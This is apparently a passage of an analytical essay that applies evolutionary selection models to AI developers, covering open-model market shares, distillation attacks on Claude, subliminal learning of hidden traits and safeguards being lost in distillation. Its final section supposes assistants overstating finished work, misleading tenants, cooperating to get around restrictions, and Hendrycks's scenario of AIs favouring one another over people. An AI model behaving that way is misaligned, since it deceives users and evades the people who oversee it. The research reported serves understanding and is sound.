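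Chinese companies changed their practice later and much faster. According to Hugging Face (2026), Baidu published no models on the site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Baidu and another developer, MiniMax, had previously preferred closed models. By August 2026, more than four fifths of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights had permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news item on Hugging Face's figures.

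Most of this is transmission in the sense of the Price equation, because existing companies changed their behavior. A norm that spread through a country in about a year could also disappear in a year, as Anthropic's pause pledge did. It would have to last much longer for selection among countries to act on it.

### China's share of open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and assigned each to China, the United States or Europe by its developer's headquarters. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the share built on European models fell from a peak of 58% in January 2024 to 4%.

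Lambert and Brand counted derivatives using the tag in which an uploader names the parent model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged to run on personal computers. Some spam still got through, and they blame it for an odd spike in June 2024.

OpenRouter is a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one connection. Among the open models on it, Chinese models' share of token use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten leading open models, so if use of a country's models was spread over many less popular ones, its share would be understated.

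*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives a very different picture, with China at 17.1% of downloads and the United States at 15.8% for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Several differences in method explain most of the discrepancy.

- It covers every kind of model, including image generators and the small classifiers that sort text or pictures, whereas Lambert and Brand kept to language models.
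- It counts at most one download of a model per user per day. If a company's automated tests fetch a small Qwen model 500 times a day, Lambert and Brand's method can count 500 downloads.
- It has separate categories for individuals without an organisation (33.8%) and for international or online groups (23.8%), so well over half of all downloads belong to no country.
- Its ranking credits the account that uploaded a model. One online group that repackages other developers' models, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of downloads, almost as much as China, and a Qwen model downloaded from its page doesn't count as Chinese.
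- Its data end in August 2025, about when China's lead in Lambert and Brand's count began.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* includes a table that gives China 44.2% for 2025. The table seems to come from the same project's public dashboard, which uses ordinary download counts without the one-per-day rule.

| What is counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of language models, Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | 70% | about 26% |
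| Downloads of language models, Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, The Decoder | 2025 | 44% | 28% |
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, one per user per day, *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |

China is ahead in every row, but its lead over the United States ranges from 8% to nearly threefold. Derivatives are the closest of these measures to biological offspring. Downloads are more like a count of living members, but a poor one, because a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers.

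All of these figures concern open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites an estimate that closed models have 80% of use and 95% of revenue. If that estimate is right, a 70% share of open-model use is only 14% of all use. On OpenRouter early in 2026, Chinese models had nearly three quarters of the tokens among leading open models but only 6–13% of all use in February, according to a CNBC figure cited in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

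That changed during the year. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that in one October week OpenRouter handled 172 trillion tokens, of which Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion and American models 19 trillion. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers choosing by price and performance, and the wider public chooses differently. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* cites a Lowy Institute analysis in which American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

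Counting tokens also gives cheap and expensive models equal weight. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), another Chinese account of Hugging Face's data, lists GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. If every Chinese token that week had sold at the first price and every American token at the second, the American models would have earned 71% of the two countries' combined revenue with 18% of the tokens. Actual prices vary a lot and some models are free, but ranking the countries by revenue instead of tokens could easily reverse their order.

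### Export controls and the descendants of Llama and Qwen

Jin and colleagues ask whether American chip restrictions pushed China towards open models. They argue that open models, which anyone can run and modify locally, become more valuable to a country when it can't be sure of its supply of advanced chips or foreign services.

As part of their evidence, they took two pairs of similarly sized official models, each with one American and one Chinese model, and looked up the fine-tuned descendants of each model on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard scored models on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions.

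| Pair | Descendants of the Llama model | Descendants of the Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B | 55 | 207 |
| Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B | 287 | 33 |

The best descendants often matched or beat the official models, and across the whole leaderboard this advantage was largest for small models. But the comparison is weak evidence about differences between countries, because Qwen has nearly four times as many descendants in one pair and Llama has nearly nine times as many in the other. The counts include only models entered on the leaderboard, which stopped adding to this data in March 2025.

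Comparing the best descendants also favours the larger family, just as a leaderboard favours the developer that tests more variants. If the scores of both families in the first pair came from the same bell curve, the best of 207 descendants would still beat the best of 55 by about half a standard deviation on average. The pairs also can't be used to judge the effect of export controls, because all four models appeared after the main controls of October 2022 and we can't tell from their scores what would have happened without them.

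The evidence about controls comes from forks, which are copies of a code repository that developers make on GitHub to use or change it. Jin and colleagues studied the weeks around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024, three of which tightened the chip controls. They compared the change in forks from China of language-model repositories with the change in forks from the United States, then subtracted the same difference for other repositories, in case Chinese activity was rising generally. Forks associated with China rose by 0.143 a week per language-model repository, or one extra fork for every seven repositories, while the American figure rose by 0.012.

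The study assigned forks to countries by time of day, counting every fork made up to and including the 17th hour as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" period includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. So the extra forks might have come from Europeans or from Americans working in the morning.

Another problem with the last event, in December 2024, is that DeepSeek released its V3 model later that month. Lambert and Brand credit V3 with putting the best Chinese open model ahead of the best American one, so a jump in forks after the event could reflect excitement about V3. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, which seems right.

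They also found that Chinese research on making models cheaper to train and run grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls. They measured this by the change in the gap between the two countries' paper counts, which would also have grown if Chinese scientists had published more on every subject without changing their emphasis.

The controls may well have encouraged openness, but imitation of DeepSeek explains the timing at least as well. The first broad controls date from October 2022, while Baidu and MiniMax turned to open release in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had become famous around the world.

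### A country or a few companies

A country's share is by definition the sum of its model families' shares. The useful question, which contextual analysis can address, is whether a family grows faster because of its country, after accounting for the family's own characteristics.

Data on derivative models show little sign of selection between national ecosystems beyond selection between individual developers. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives, and Qwen alone accounted for 69%. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese developers work under the same laws and hire from the same universities as Qwen's developer, yet together they had only about one percentage point. Europe's peak share of 58% similarly came mostly from one French company, Mistral, whose own share had reached 57% a month earlier. China's rise and Europe's fall in this data therefore mostly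 reflect Qwen's rise and Mistral's fall.

Token use fits a national effect better. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter and Xiaomi had 27.2%, and the five leading models in the October week came from five different Chinese companies. Something these companies share is helping them, but it could be low prices, which are a trait of each model family. Separating the effect of price from that of country would require several cheap American models for comparison.

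Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Among large American open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 20 times the benchmark's downloads after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super had 11 times after two. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, never reached the benchmark, but another, GLM-5, had 20 times its benchmark's downloads after a month. These cases show that a model's country of origin alone doesn't determine its success.

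The best evidence for a national effect is that researchers tend to use models from their own country. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific papers to identify the language models they used. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 15.4% of those with Chinese-named authors but no Chinese institution and 9.2% of the rest. These figures are adjusted for date and field. Papers from Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use non-Chinese open models, so a general preference for open models doesn't explain the difference.

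These three groups made up about 25%, 14% and 61% of the 2026 papers, which implies that about 17% of all the papers used a Chinese open model. If Chinese institutions had chosen these models only as often as unconnected authors did, the total would be about 10%. Home preference therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the Chinese models' share. The estimate is rough because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

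Even this advantage may come from the models rather than their country. Chinese developers probably train their models on more Chinese text, and a model that writes good Chinese would appeal to Chinese researchers wherever its developer was based. Access also matters, since some American companies don't offer their services in China. That country effect depends on laws and company policies, and could end if those change.

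Researchers outside China also adopted Chinese models, whose share of papers with no link to China rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026. Dunivin breaks down the growth of all open models, whose share of single-family papers rose by 23.1 percentage points, in a way that resembles the Price equation. Changes within the three author groups contributed 23.9 points, and changes in the groups' relative size contributed −0.8. So a larger Chinese share of the papers doesn't explain the rise.

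### Daughters abroad

National ecosystems have fitness in the MLS1 sense, because their shares grow and shrink. MLS2 fitness depends on producing daughter ecosystems, which are hard to find. A country's AI sector doesn't split in two or send out a colony that then develops by itself, so every country's MLS2 fitness is zero.

South Korea comes closest to a possible case of selection among national ecosystems. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* cites a Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the parents of 49.3% of them, up from 1.2% in 2023, while the share with American parents fell from 79.5% to 35.9%. Qwen models alone were the parents of 46.8% of the total.

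Some models have Chinese weights and Korean makers, and often presumably Korean data and customers. Lambert and Brand's method would count them as Chinese offspring because it follows the weights, while a Korean official deciding whether the country's industry is growing would count them as Korean. Both ways of assigning parents are reasonable, but they are incompatible, so the population has no single fitness value.

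A model family has passed from China to Korea, but the rest of the ecosystem has not. Korea keeps its own laws, universities and budget, and has put about 200 billion won (some $151 million) into a programme to build its own models. Its government named five national champions in 2025, and 14.9% of the releases in the think tank's count had Korean parent models. Traits also cross borders when governments copy one another's policies and when developers train on the outputs of foreign models. Such copying lowers *F* between countries, as it does between developers.

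### How much a few countries can show

Lambert and Brand compare three regions, and their European region contains only two developers, Mistral and Hugging Face. Three regions can be ranked in six ways, so a trait with no effect would still match the order of growth one time in six by chance. China also differs from the other two regions in many ways. It has Five-Year Plans, a very large home market in its own language, and Alibaba, and it is subject to American chip controls. Each of these fits China's rise equally well, and more careful statistics can't separate their effects with only one such region.

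Between late 2023 and early 2026, Europe, the United States and China each in turn held more than half of downloads and new derivatives. Europe's share of derivatives fell to about a fourteenth of its peak in 25 months, but its universities, power grids and public budgets didn't shrink nearly as much. Slow-changing national traits could affect which countries can produce a leading model at all, but they are a poor explanation for who leads in a given year. The releases of a few companies explain that much better.

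Researchers could learn more from differences within countries, for example by following several model families from each country that differ in price, size and licence. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad but kept its staff and methods would come even closer to an experiment, because its country would change while its own traits stayed nearly the same.

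## Copying between lineages and developers

Anthropic's founders took methods with them from OpenAI, much as offspring inherit genes from a parent. A company with no such connection could have copied the same methods from published papers. Biologists call the first route vertical transmission and the second horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between entities that are not parent and offspring. Boudry and Friederich also distinguish oblique transmission, in which a trait comes from an older generation but not from a parent, as would happen if a developer trained a new model on the answers of a rival's year-old one. Horizontal and oblique transmission have the same effect on differences between developers, so "horizontal" covers both here.

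### What copying does to group differences

Suppose that in each round every agent has a chance *m* of replacing its settings with those of an agent picked at random from the whole industry. If a fraction *Z* of a developer's agents cooperate and the industry average is *z̄*, the developer's next fraction is

*Z′ = (1 − m)Z + mz̄*

Random copying favours neither type, so the industry average stays the same. But every developer's distance from that average shrinks by a factor of 1 − *m*, and the variance between developers shrinks by the square of that factor. The between-group share of variance becomes

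*F′ = (1 − m)²F*

The exchange of agents that cut *F* from 0.36 to 0.09 in the two-developer example corresponds to *m* = ½. Slower copying has the same effect over more rounds. If *m* is only 10%, copying alone cuts *F* from 0.36 to 0.19 in three rounds, just below the 0.2 that cooperation needed to spread.

Traits that depend on a model's weights already have an *F* of 1, which copying can't lower gradually. Instead, as copying spreads such a trait from five of ten equal developers to nine and then to all ten, the total variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 to zero. Selection on the trait slows and then stops, because the developers no longer differ in it.

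Developers copy what seems to work, so a trait can spread much faster than the developer that introduced it grows. That developer then gets less of the benefit. If a developer pays to invent something and its rivals adopt it within weeks, everyone's fitness rises, and the inventor's market share may hardly change.

### Distillation

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes horizontal transmission when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. The most detailed accusation of such copying is in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), where Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

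MiniMax's requests to Claude concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot's also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

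OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

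These are accusations by competitors. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, but did not release the records. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. China has rejected the claims. Copying also happens in the other direction. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

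A distiller collects only a small sample of the teacher's behavior. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens, probably less than 1% of what a large model is trained on. The distiller chooses what to sample, and Anthropic argues that the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to be copied along with its abilities. Anthropic gives no test results, but the reasoning is plausible, since a distiller who requests thousands of working programs will get very few refusals to train on.

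If Anthropic is right, distillation makes developers more alike in ability but not in safeguards. Without copying, a careful developer could hope that customers would accept its restrictions to get a more capable model. Copying erodes its lead in capability, but the restrictions still count against it with customers.

Distillation may be getting harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%, by the company's own estimate. Tom's Hardware notes that foreign developers have also been buying records of conversations other people held through legitimate accounts, which such defences might not catch.

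### Traits that nobody asked for

Distillation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the training text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the sequences. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, compared with 12% for models trained on the output of a model with no favourite.

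The effect appeared with preferences for ten animals and trees, and with harmful behaviour too. Students of a teacher that had learned bad behaviour encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the data (EFE, *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*). Code and written-out reasoning also carried traits.

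Transfer happened mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, and a simplified version is short. Let the student start from weights *θ* and the teacher have weights *θ + d*, where *d* is a small change that includes the love of owls. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *JᵀJd*. The part of this step that points along *d* is proportional to

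*d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²*

and a square can't be negative. So training on the teacher's output for any input at all, including lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, but never moves it away. If the two models began from different random weights, *d* is not small and the approximation fails.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that an instruction to love an animal causes in the teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift to a teacher without the instruction, the students picked up the preference. A shift taken from one model usually helped predict numbers that the same model wrote under the same influence, but shifts from OLMo, an open model,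 made numbers from Qwen harder to predict.

The owl signal passes only between models in the same family of weights, so there is a compatibility barrier between lineages, a little like the one that stops distant species from interbreeding. Bacteria face a much lower barrier when they exchange genes, because nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and a gene that works in one species often works in another.

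In later experiments, the barrier was lower in some conditions and the effect less reliable in others. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depended on the rank of the adapter, which is the width of its two small tables. One student of a teacher that favored wolves gave wolf answers 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% without any training. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training cut the rate to 12.9%. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, or in any model when training adjusted all the weights.

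Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on the last point. They obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. That model is more than forty times smaller than the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues mainly studied, so both results could be correct. Tang and colleagues also varied the relationship between teacher and student. They had to train their own models to do this, because models released as having different starting weights turned out to share them.

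| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Usually, therefore, only a trace of the preference passes between unrelated models. The barrier nearly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text, with preferences passing in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But those probabilities include the animal's name, so the trait is not really hidden. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names in one test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller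 to the larger. A rival that collects Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts mostly gets finished text, for which the barrier is high.

Hidden traits may thus spread mainly inside model families. A developer is most exposed when it trains a model on the output of its predecessor and starts from the same base. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that bad behaviour passes from teacher to student even if the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it. Outsiders who build on the same open model are also exposed to one another. Qwen's many descendants are an example, though the different Qwen releases do not all share one base.

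A trait passed from one model to another can also show up in a different kind of output. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used numbers to teach a student model to prefer an animal, then used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator, which drew the animal more often. They could also identify nearly every student's trait from its weights alone, even when the trait never appeared in the images, so a developer might be able to screen for inherited preferences that ordinary tests would miss.

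### Methods as genes

Developers often copy methods rather than weights or answers, and these methods reach rivals through papers and shared code. In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The design has spread regardless of Google's market share, so its fitness is separate from Google's.

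Methods meet Lewontin's conditions fairly well because they vary, people copy them, and some spread much further than others. For instance, there are several versions of training a student model on its own text while a teacher model scores it. Thinking Machines Lab published one that estimates the gap between the two models from the single token the student chose, while Tang and colleagues calculated the gap over all possible tokens. In Hull's terms, the method is the replicator, and the models and developers that use it are the interactors. Copying the code reproduces a method exactly, whereas working from a paper's description may reproduce it only loosely.

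When a developer adopts a rival's method, the change counts as transmission in a population of developers but as selection in a population of methods, because one method has gained a user and another has lost one.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tries to measure evolution in methods of this kind. Spiro collected 935 experiments in which researchers had removed or changed one component of a model. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms that Spiro used for comparison, only 3 to 5% of mutations were beneficial. Mutations are random, though, whereas researchers choose which parts to remove. All the improvements also came from experiments that a language model extracted from the papers, and the 140 that Spiro collected by hand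 included none.

Spiro also lists 14 architectural traits that different groups invented independently three to five times each. Attention, which lets a model weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and gating, which controls how much information passes through, were each invented five times. A stricter count, which requires different fields of application and no shared authors, leaves four inventions of each. Spiro calls the counts upper bounds, acknowledging that even under the stricter criteria, someone who works on images could have read a paper about language.

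Spiro calculates that such reinvention is about 50,000 times more frequent per lineage in AI than in biology, assuming about 20 major research groups. Spiro attributes this to directed search, but copying seems at least as good an explanation, since the groups read one another's papers and so are hardly separate lineages.

Biologists distinguish copying from convergence by looking at details that make no difference to function. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, but the light-sensing cells face the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate, which suggests separate origins. AI designs also have arbitrary details, so a shared constant or bug is good evidence of copying. The 2017 Transformer paper used the number 10,000 in its formula for marking the position of words, and the first Llama models used the same number in a quite different formula, though nothing about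 language requires it.

Publication dates also help. If two groups publish the same idea within weeks, neither is likely to have learned it from the other's paper. If the second group publishes a year later, it is hard to tell whether it copied the idea without checking what its members had read. Applying these tests to Spiro's 14 traits would probably leave far fewer independent inventions, but I expect a few simple ideas would still qualify, since people working on the same problem often find the same solution.

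### Staff and shared text

Some unpublished knowledge spreads between developers when people change jobs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. Unlike spin-offs, such moves connect existing companies. California, where many American developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

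If each developer hired 15% of its staff from rivals every year and those people kept their old habits, differences in habit between developers would halve in a little over four years, which is slow compared with distillation. In practice newcomers also adapt to their new employer, which slows the convergence further. But people bring knowledge that a distiller can't get from a model's answers, such as which experiments failed and how carefully a team checks its results before a release. Careful habits may therefore spread between companies more readily through hiring than through model outputs.

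Different developers' models also become alike without copying one another, because they train on much of the same text. Spiro describes a companion study in which three models from different companies estimated probabilities for 568 questions about future events. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The models were overconfident and underconfident on the same topics as people had been before ChatGPT existed, which points to human writing as the common source.

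A common source affects the industry average differently from copying between developers. If each developer moves a fraction *m* of the way towards a level *h* set by the shared text, differences between developers are still multiplied by 1 − *m*, but the industry average *z̄* moves by *m(h − z̄)*. A trait could become universal this way even if the developers that have it are losing customers.

### Safety practices adopted from rivals

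In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic committed to the first, embedding outside evaluators in the company, without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Convergence is not a plausible explanation, since Altman named what he was matching. It is less clear whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic when it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The similarities could come from imitation or from ideas the companies already shared.

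If a company scores 1 for committing to embedded evaluators, the average score of the two companies, weighted by their summer run-rate revenue, rose from 0.62 to 1. The whole rise of 0.38 is transmission, and neither company had to gain customers for it to happen. Imitation also protects the practice from selection, because when both companies accept the same burdensome check, neither loses market share by doing so.

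A pledge is much easier to copy than a practice. Two companies could both have embedded evaluators but give them very different access, or different freedom to publish what they find. Only a promise spread in September, and how faithfully it was copied will depend on how each company carries it out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed from processes that guard the whole field against a race to the bottom. Anthropic thinks these processes require verifiable coordination between government and industry. Embedded evaluators are well suited to imitation because a company can adopt them alone and rivals can see that it has. Rivals cannot see an internal decision to delay a risky experiment, so they cannot copy it.

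Rival developers also cooperate to stop copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). If the effort works, defensive methods will spread within this group, while abilities will spread less easily to other developers. The three would then become more alike, and their differences from other developers would last longer.

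### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. According to Hugging Face's figures, the gap is two to five months. The gap roughly measures how long an ability remains exclusive to the companies that keep their weights private.

A difference in ability that lasts four months can affect market share. If Anthropic kept gaining on OpenAI as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would double in that time. Ability was not the only cause of that gain, so this only roughly indicates how fast customers can move. But selection among founding teams works over years, so it can't act on differences that vanish so soon.

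A leading developer can stay ahead even if each of its new abilities reaches open models four months later. If it gains one ability a month, it always has four that open models lack. Over a longer period, selection could favour the capacity to keep finding new abilities, which a rival can't obtain by collecting answers.

The lag also doesn't measure how much of the catching up is copying. Open developers may use distillation, published methods, newly hired staff or their own ideas. Anthropic's new defences offer a partial test. If distillation from closed models accounts for much of the catching up, and other companies' defences improve as well, the lag should grow during 2027. If the lag stays at about four months, other channels or independent work probably matter more.

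### Tangled descent and bacteria

Boudry and Friederich count horizontal transmission among the reasons to doubt that natural selection will shape AI as it shaped animals. In the clearest biological cases, individuals inherit from very few parents, and descent forms a tree whose branches stay apart. They argue that AI developers share improvements across lineages so freely that the branches tangle, and natural selection then "loses traction". Boudry and Friederich note a difficulty for this argument, since bacteria often acquire genes from unrelated bacteria and still evolve very effectively.

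The amount of copying matters because a lead can build up only if most of it survives each generation, as with daughter firms. Bacteria inherit most of their genes from the cell that divided, so their lineages can diverge widely. If rivals copy half of every lead before the next generation, the lead never exceeds what selection adds in a single generation. In abilities, AI developers seem much closer to these rivals than to bacteria, and Boudry and Friederich are right on that point.

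The bacterial reply is right about genes rather than lineages. When a gene for antibiotic resistance jumps between species in a hospital, it multiplies without any single species having to take over. Selection on the gene works very well because the gene can move from a failing host to a better one. Exchange can even speed up adaptation, since one cell can combine useful genes that arose in two others, while a strictly vertical lineage would have to evolve both. Similarly, selection among published methods can be strong while selection among the companies that use them is weak.

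This helps Hendrycks less than it might seem to. His argument needs selfish traits to build up in AI systems, but methods spread because researchers find them useful, so researchers' judgement still decides which ones multiply. Hidden traits might escape that judgement. They pass readily from a model to students with the same base but poorly between unrelated models, so their lines of descent are much less mixed than those of abilities. If ordinary vertical selection still acts on AI models, it will probably act on the traits that rivals can't see well enough to copy.

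## What selection at several levels predicts about cooperation

An AI system can be cooperative in three largely independent ways. It can work well with other instances from the same developer, treat its users and the public well, or deal fairly with rival developers' systems. For example, a builder's purchasing agent might run on one developer's model and a timber merchant's sales agent on another's. The purchasing agent might share its notes with the builder's other agents, admit to the builder that it forgot to ask about delivery, and keep a promise it made to the sales agent. When fitness is measured as later market share, competition between developers rewards these three kinds of cooperation to very different degrees.

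### Copies, customers and rivals

Competition should favour agents that work well with others from the same developer. For any trait that depends on the weights, *F* is close to 1, so the rule *bF > c* requires only that the help benefits the recipient more than it sets back the helper. A customer who hires 50 agents to rewrite a large program pays for a program that works, so developers whose agents coordinate well should gain customers.

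The prediction is weaker for habits that come from prompts and skill files. These vary among one developer's instances, so an operator who copies the instances with the best individual scores may end up with agents that leave the shared work to others. The developer also gains only when its agents cooperate on the customer's task. Cooperation to get around a restriction can do it great harm. The prediction would fail if customers who buy the work of whole teams of agents didn't move towards the developers whose agents work best together.

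Treating users well benefits a developer only if users can notice bad treatment and act on it. Suppose an assistant overstates how much of a task it has finished, and the good impression adds 5 points to its developer's growth. If customers find out, enough leave to cut growth by 20 points. With a probability *v* of discovery, the expected gain is 5 − 20*v*, so overstating helps the developer on average whenever *v* is below 25%. Harris's result on deception describes the extreme case, in which fooling the evaluators simply adds to fitness.

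For the public, *v* is usually lower still. If a landlord's AI assistant writes misleading letters to tenants, *v* is effectively zero unless a court or regulator steps in. So competition should remove the faults that customers can see and leave the ones they can't. This prediction would be wrong if hidden faults declined as fast as visible ones in a market without audits or liability.

Competition actually discourages a developer from helping its rivals' systems. Suppose *n* developers have equal shares, and one of them builds agents that spend *c* of its growth to add *b* to the growth of some other developer. The rivals' growth rises by *b/(n − 1)* on average, so the helpful developer's growth changes relative to theirs by

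*−c − b/(n − 1)*

which is negative for any real help. In the terms of Hamilton's rule, relatedness to a rival is −1/(n − 1), or −1 when there are only two developers. Negative relatedness can even make it pay to do harm, which biologists call spite. In a two-developer market, an agent that spends 1 to cost the rival 3 puts its own developer 2 ahead. With ten developers the same act leaves it 0.67 behind, because the other eight benefit without paying.

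Rivals' systems could still cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Say that each agent gains *b* when the other helps and pays *c* to help, that after any meeting there is a probability *δ* of another, and that each refuses to help again once the other has cheated. Always helping is worth *(b − c)/(1 − δ)* in total, while cheating once is worth *b*, so helping is better when

*δ > c/b*

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of another meeting has to exceed a third for selection to favor cooperation. But this threshold is based on absolute gains, and if two developers split the whole market and gain equally, neither gains any share. They profit together only if the gain comes from outside, for example from customers who pay more because the developers' sales agents have stopped undercutting each other. Cooperation between rivals' systems can therefore harm everyone else.

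Customers might reward fair dealing between rivals' systems. If timber merchants learned that agents running on a certain model keep their word, builders would get better terms by using that model, provided merchants could tell which model they were dealing with. Without repeated meetings or known identities, we should expect agents not to make sacrifices for a rival's system. This prediction would fail if tests of anonymous, one-off dealings showed agents making more of these sacrifices with each new release.

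### Hendrycks on AI systems that side with one another

Hendrycks worries that evolution will make AI systems cooperate with each other and leave people out. He reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain altruistic behavior, such as vampire bats regurgitating blood for hungry group members, and argues that most of these mechanisms won't help people and may backfire.

Hendrycks's first mechanism is reciprocity, either direct, where the one you help repays you, or indirect, where helping earns a reputation that leads others to help you. He argues that an AI would return favours only while people have something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable than any human, they would gain little from working with us, much as people seldom cooperate with ravens, but they could still gain from working with one another.

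Hendrycks's comparison with ravens leaves out control over resources. People ignore ravens partly because ravens don't control anything people need. An AI system far better than any person at every intellectual task would still depend on people for electricity, chips and legal permission to operate, as long as people controlled those things. Reciprocity depends on what the other side can give or withhold, which is separate from its intelligence. So Hendrycks's conclusion needs the further premise that people will hand over these resources. He argues for that premise elsewhere, on the grounds that competition pushes companies to delegate more and more.

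Hendrycks argues that kin selection would make AIs nepotistic, because they have far more kinship with one another than with people, who are more closely related to cows than to AIs. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that kin selection needs the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when *rb > c* requires it to be smaller. The correct rule supports his point about people, since kin selection can't favor costly help when relatedness is near zero.

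Hendrycks's claim about kinship among AIs is harder to defend, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends on the population being compared, not on overall resemblance. Among AI models competing for customers, two instances of one model are close relatives, but two rival developers' models are not, however similar they seem to us. If people and AIs compete in the same population, any two AIs resemble each other more than either resembles a person, and Hendrycks's conclusion follows. People and AI agents already compete for some work, but employers decide who gets it, and an agent that favoured other AIs over its employer would be a poor choice.

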